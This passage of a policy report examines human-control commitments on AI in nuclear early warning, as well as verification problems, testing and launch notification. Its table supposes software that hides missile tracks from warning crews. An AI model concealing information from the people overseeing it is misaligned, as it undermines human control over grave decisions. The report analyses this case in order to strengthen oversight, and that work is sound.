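On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In the last point, they repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI, early warning or human control.

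The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*), so its signature on even a vague promise of talks is some progress. The United States and China could also use the dialogue to ask Russia for the commitment they made to each other in 2024.

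The table applies each commitment to three hypothetical systems. In the first, a machine orders the launch. In the second, AI alone judges whether an attack is under way, and a leader then decides how to respond. In the third, software hides tracks from the warning crew.

| Commitment | Rules out a machine ordering a launch? | Rules out AI alone judging an attack? | Rules out software hiding tracks? |
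|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Only on a strict reading |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Probably | Only on a strict reading |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Yes | Probably | Only on a strict reading |
| Biden–Xi agreement, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| US defence act, 2024 | Yes, as policy | No | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
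| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Yes, on Bessent's account | Only on the broadest wording | No |
| Three-way declaration, 2026 | No | No | No |

### States that have promised nothing

Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have made no known public promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control when AI is involved. Pakistan's commitment appears to rest on its endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint.

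These silences probably have different causes. Russia may not want to explain how Perimeter works. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a promise about them. India told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential, according to Saalman, but it has not said the same about nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole power over its nuclear weapons but places no limit on software.

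The lack of a promise of human control does not show that a country's system is dangerous. Russia, for example, has a documented practice of having staff check launch detections. China has promised human control of the launch decision but has not disclosed who assesses an attack.

### Why outsiders cannot check

Arms control has usually dealt with objects that other states can count, such as missile silos, which are visible from space and take months to build. Under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit missile bases up to 18 times a year. Software is harder to verify because it has no visible size and an operator can replace it in minutes.

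Even a state that opened its warning centres to inspectors would be hard to check. The inspectors could read the code and calculate a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, they could use it to confirm the computer still held the same version. But if engineers updated the software every week, 18 visits a year would cover at most 35 per cent of the versions. The host could also run a second program on a computer the inspectors never saw.

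No state is likely to allow inspection of its code, because an enemy could learn from it how the system separates missiles from clutter, and so how to hide a missile. Inspection also would not establish how much the people do, since an officer who approves every alert within two seconds still satisfies the wording of most of these promises.

Vague wording makes the problem worse, because nobody can verify that states are following a rule whose meaning they have not agreed on. Su and colleagues observe that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it must cover, and that some may consider a person to be in control even if that person can only interrupt the machine.

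Domestic institutions can do more to verify these promises. The US Congress's audit office examined NORAD's computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and published its criticisms. It could also check whether a person really reviews each report of attack, and allies and rivals could read the unclassified results. China, Russia and North Korea have no comparable independent auditor. Promises that can't be verified still have some value, because they give officers and engineers a reason to object to a design that breaks them.

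### Testing standards and warning procedures

Su and colleagues recommend starting with small, achievable steps, including standards for safety and reliability testing. They also suggest that nuclear-armed states tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

An agreed test would face the same secrecy problem. Checking that a system misses no more than one attack in 100 would take about 300 simulated attacks. Someone other than the system's developers would have to write them, because the developers must not see them before the test. But a rival who wrote them and learned the results would find out which attacks the system missed.

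Tests for false alarms are a better subject for cooperation because each state is safer if its rivals' warning systems produce fewer false alarms. States could share recordings of sun glare, falling rocket bodies and research launches without revealing how well they detect a real attack, though they would have to guard against deliberately corrupted data. Shared tests would improve warning systems more reliably than they would verify them, because no state could prove that it had tested the software its crews used.

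Governments could also exchange descriptions of their warning procedures. The most useful facts would be whether two types of sensor must agree before leaders hear of an attack, whether people can see each sensor's reading separately, and who may cancel a warning. Strategic Command's partly redacted instruction from 2011 shows that a state can release much of this information. If China stated that it requires confirmation from two sensors, that would address a specific American worry, though outsiders would have to take the statement largely on trust. Publishing too much could help an enemy convincingly fake an attack or hide a real one.

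Sharing live warning data would provide stronger evidence, since each side could compare the other's reports with its own. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share this data, but it never opened.

### Launch notification

Advance notice of missile tests is the easiest measure to check. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any test of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each state can check the notices it receives against the launches its satellites detect, without inspecting anything or seeing any software.

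A matched notice helps crews recognise a test and also gives engineers a reliable label for training. The notice should arrive as structured data as well as a diplomatic message, so it does not get lost in an office, as Norway's apparently did in 1995.

Notification does not cover the thousands of missiles fired in wars, and an attacker could disguise a first shot as an announced test. So crews should treat a notice as one piece of evidence and keep tracking the missile until its path shows that it will land in the announced impact area. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement on ballistic missile tests since 2005, but it does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

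Russia and China signed their own notification agreement in 2009, so two of the three pairs of states behind the Shenzhen declaration have already accepted the idea. The United States and China have no publicly known standing agreement of this kind, and they could negotiate one without revealing how their warning software works.
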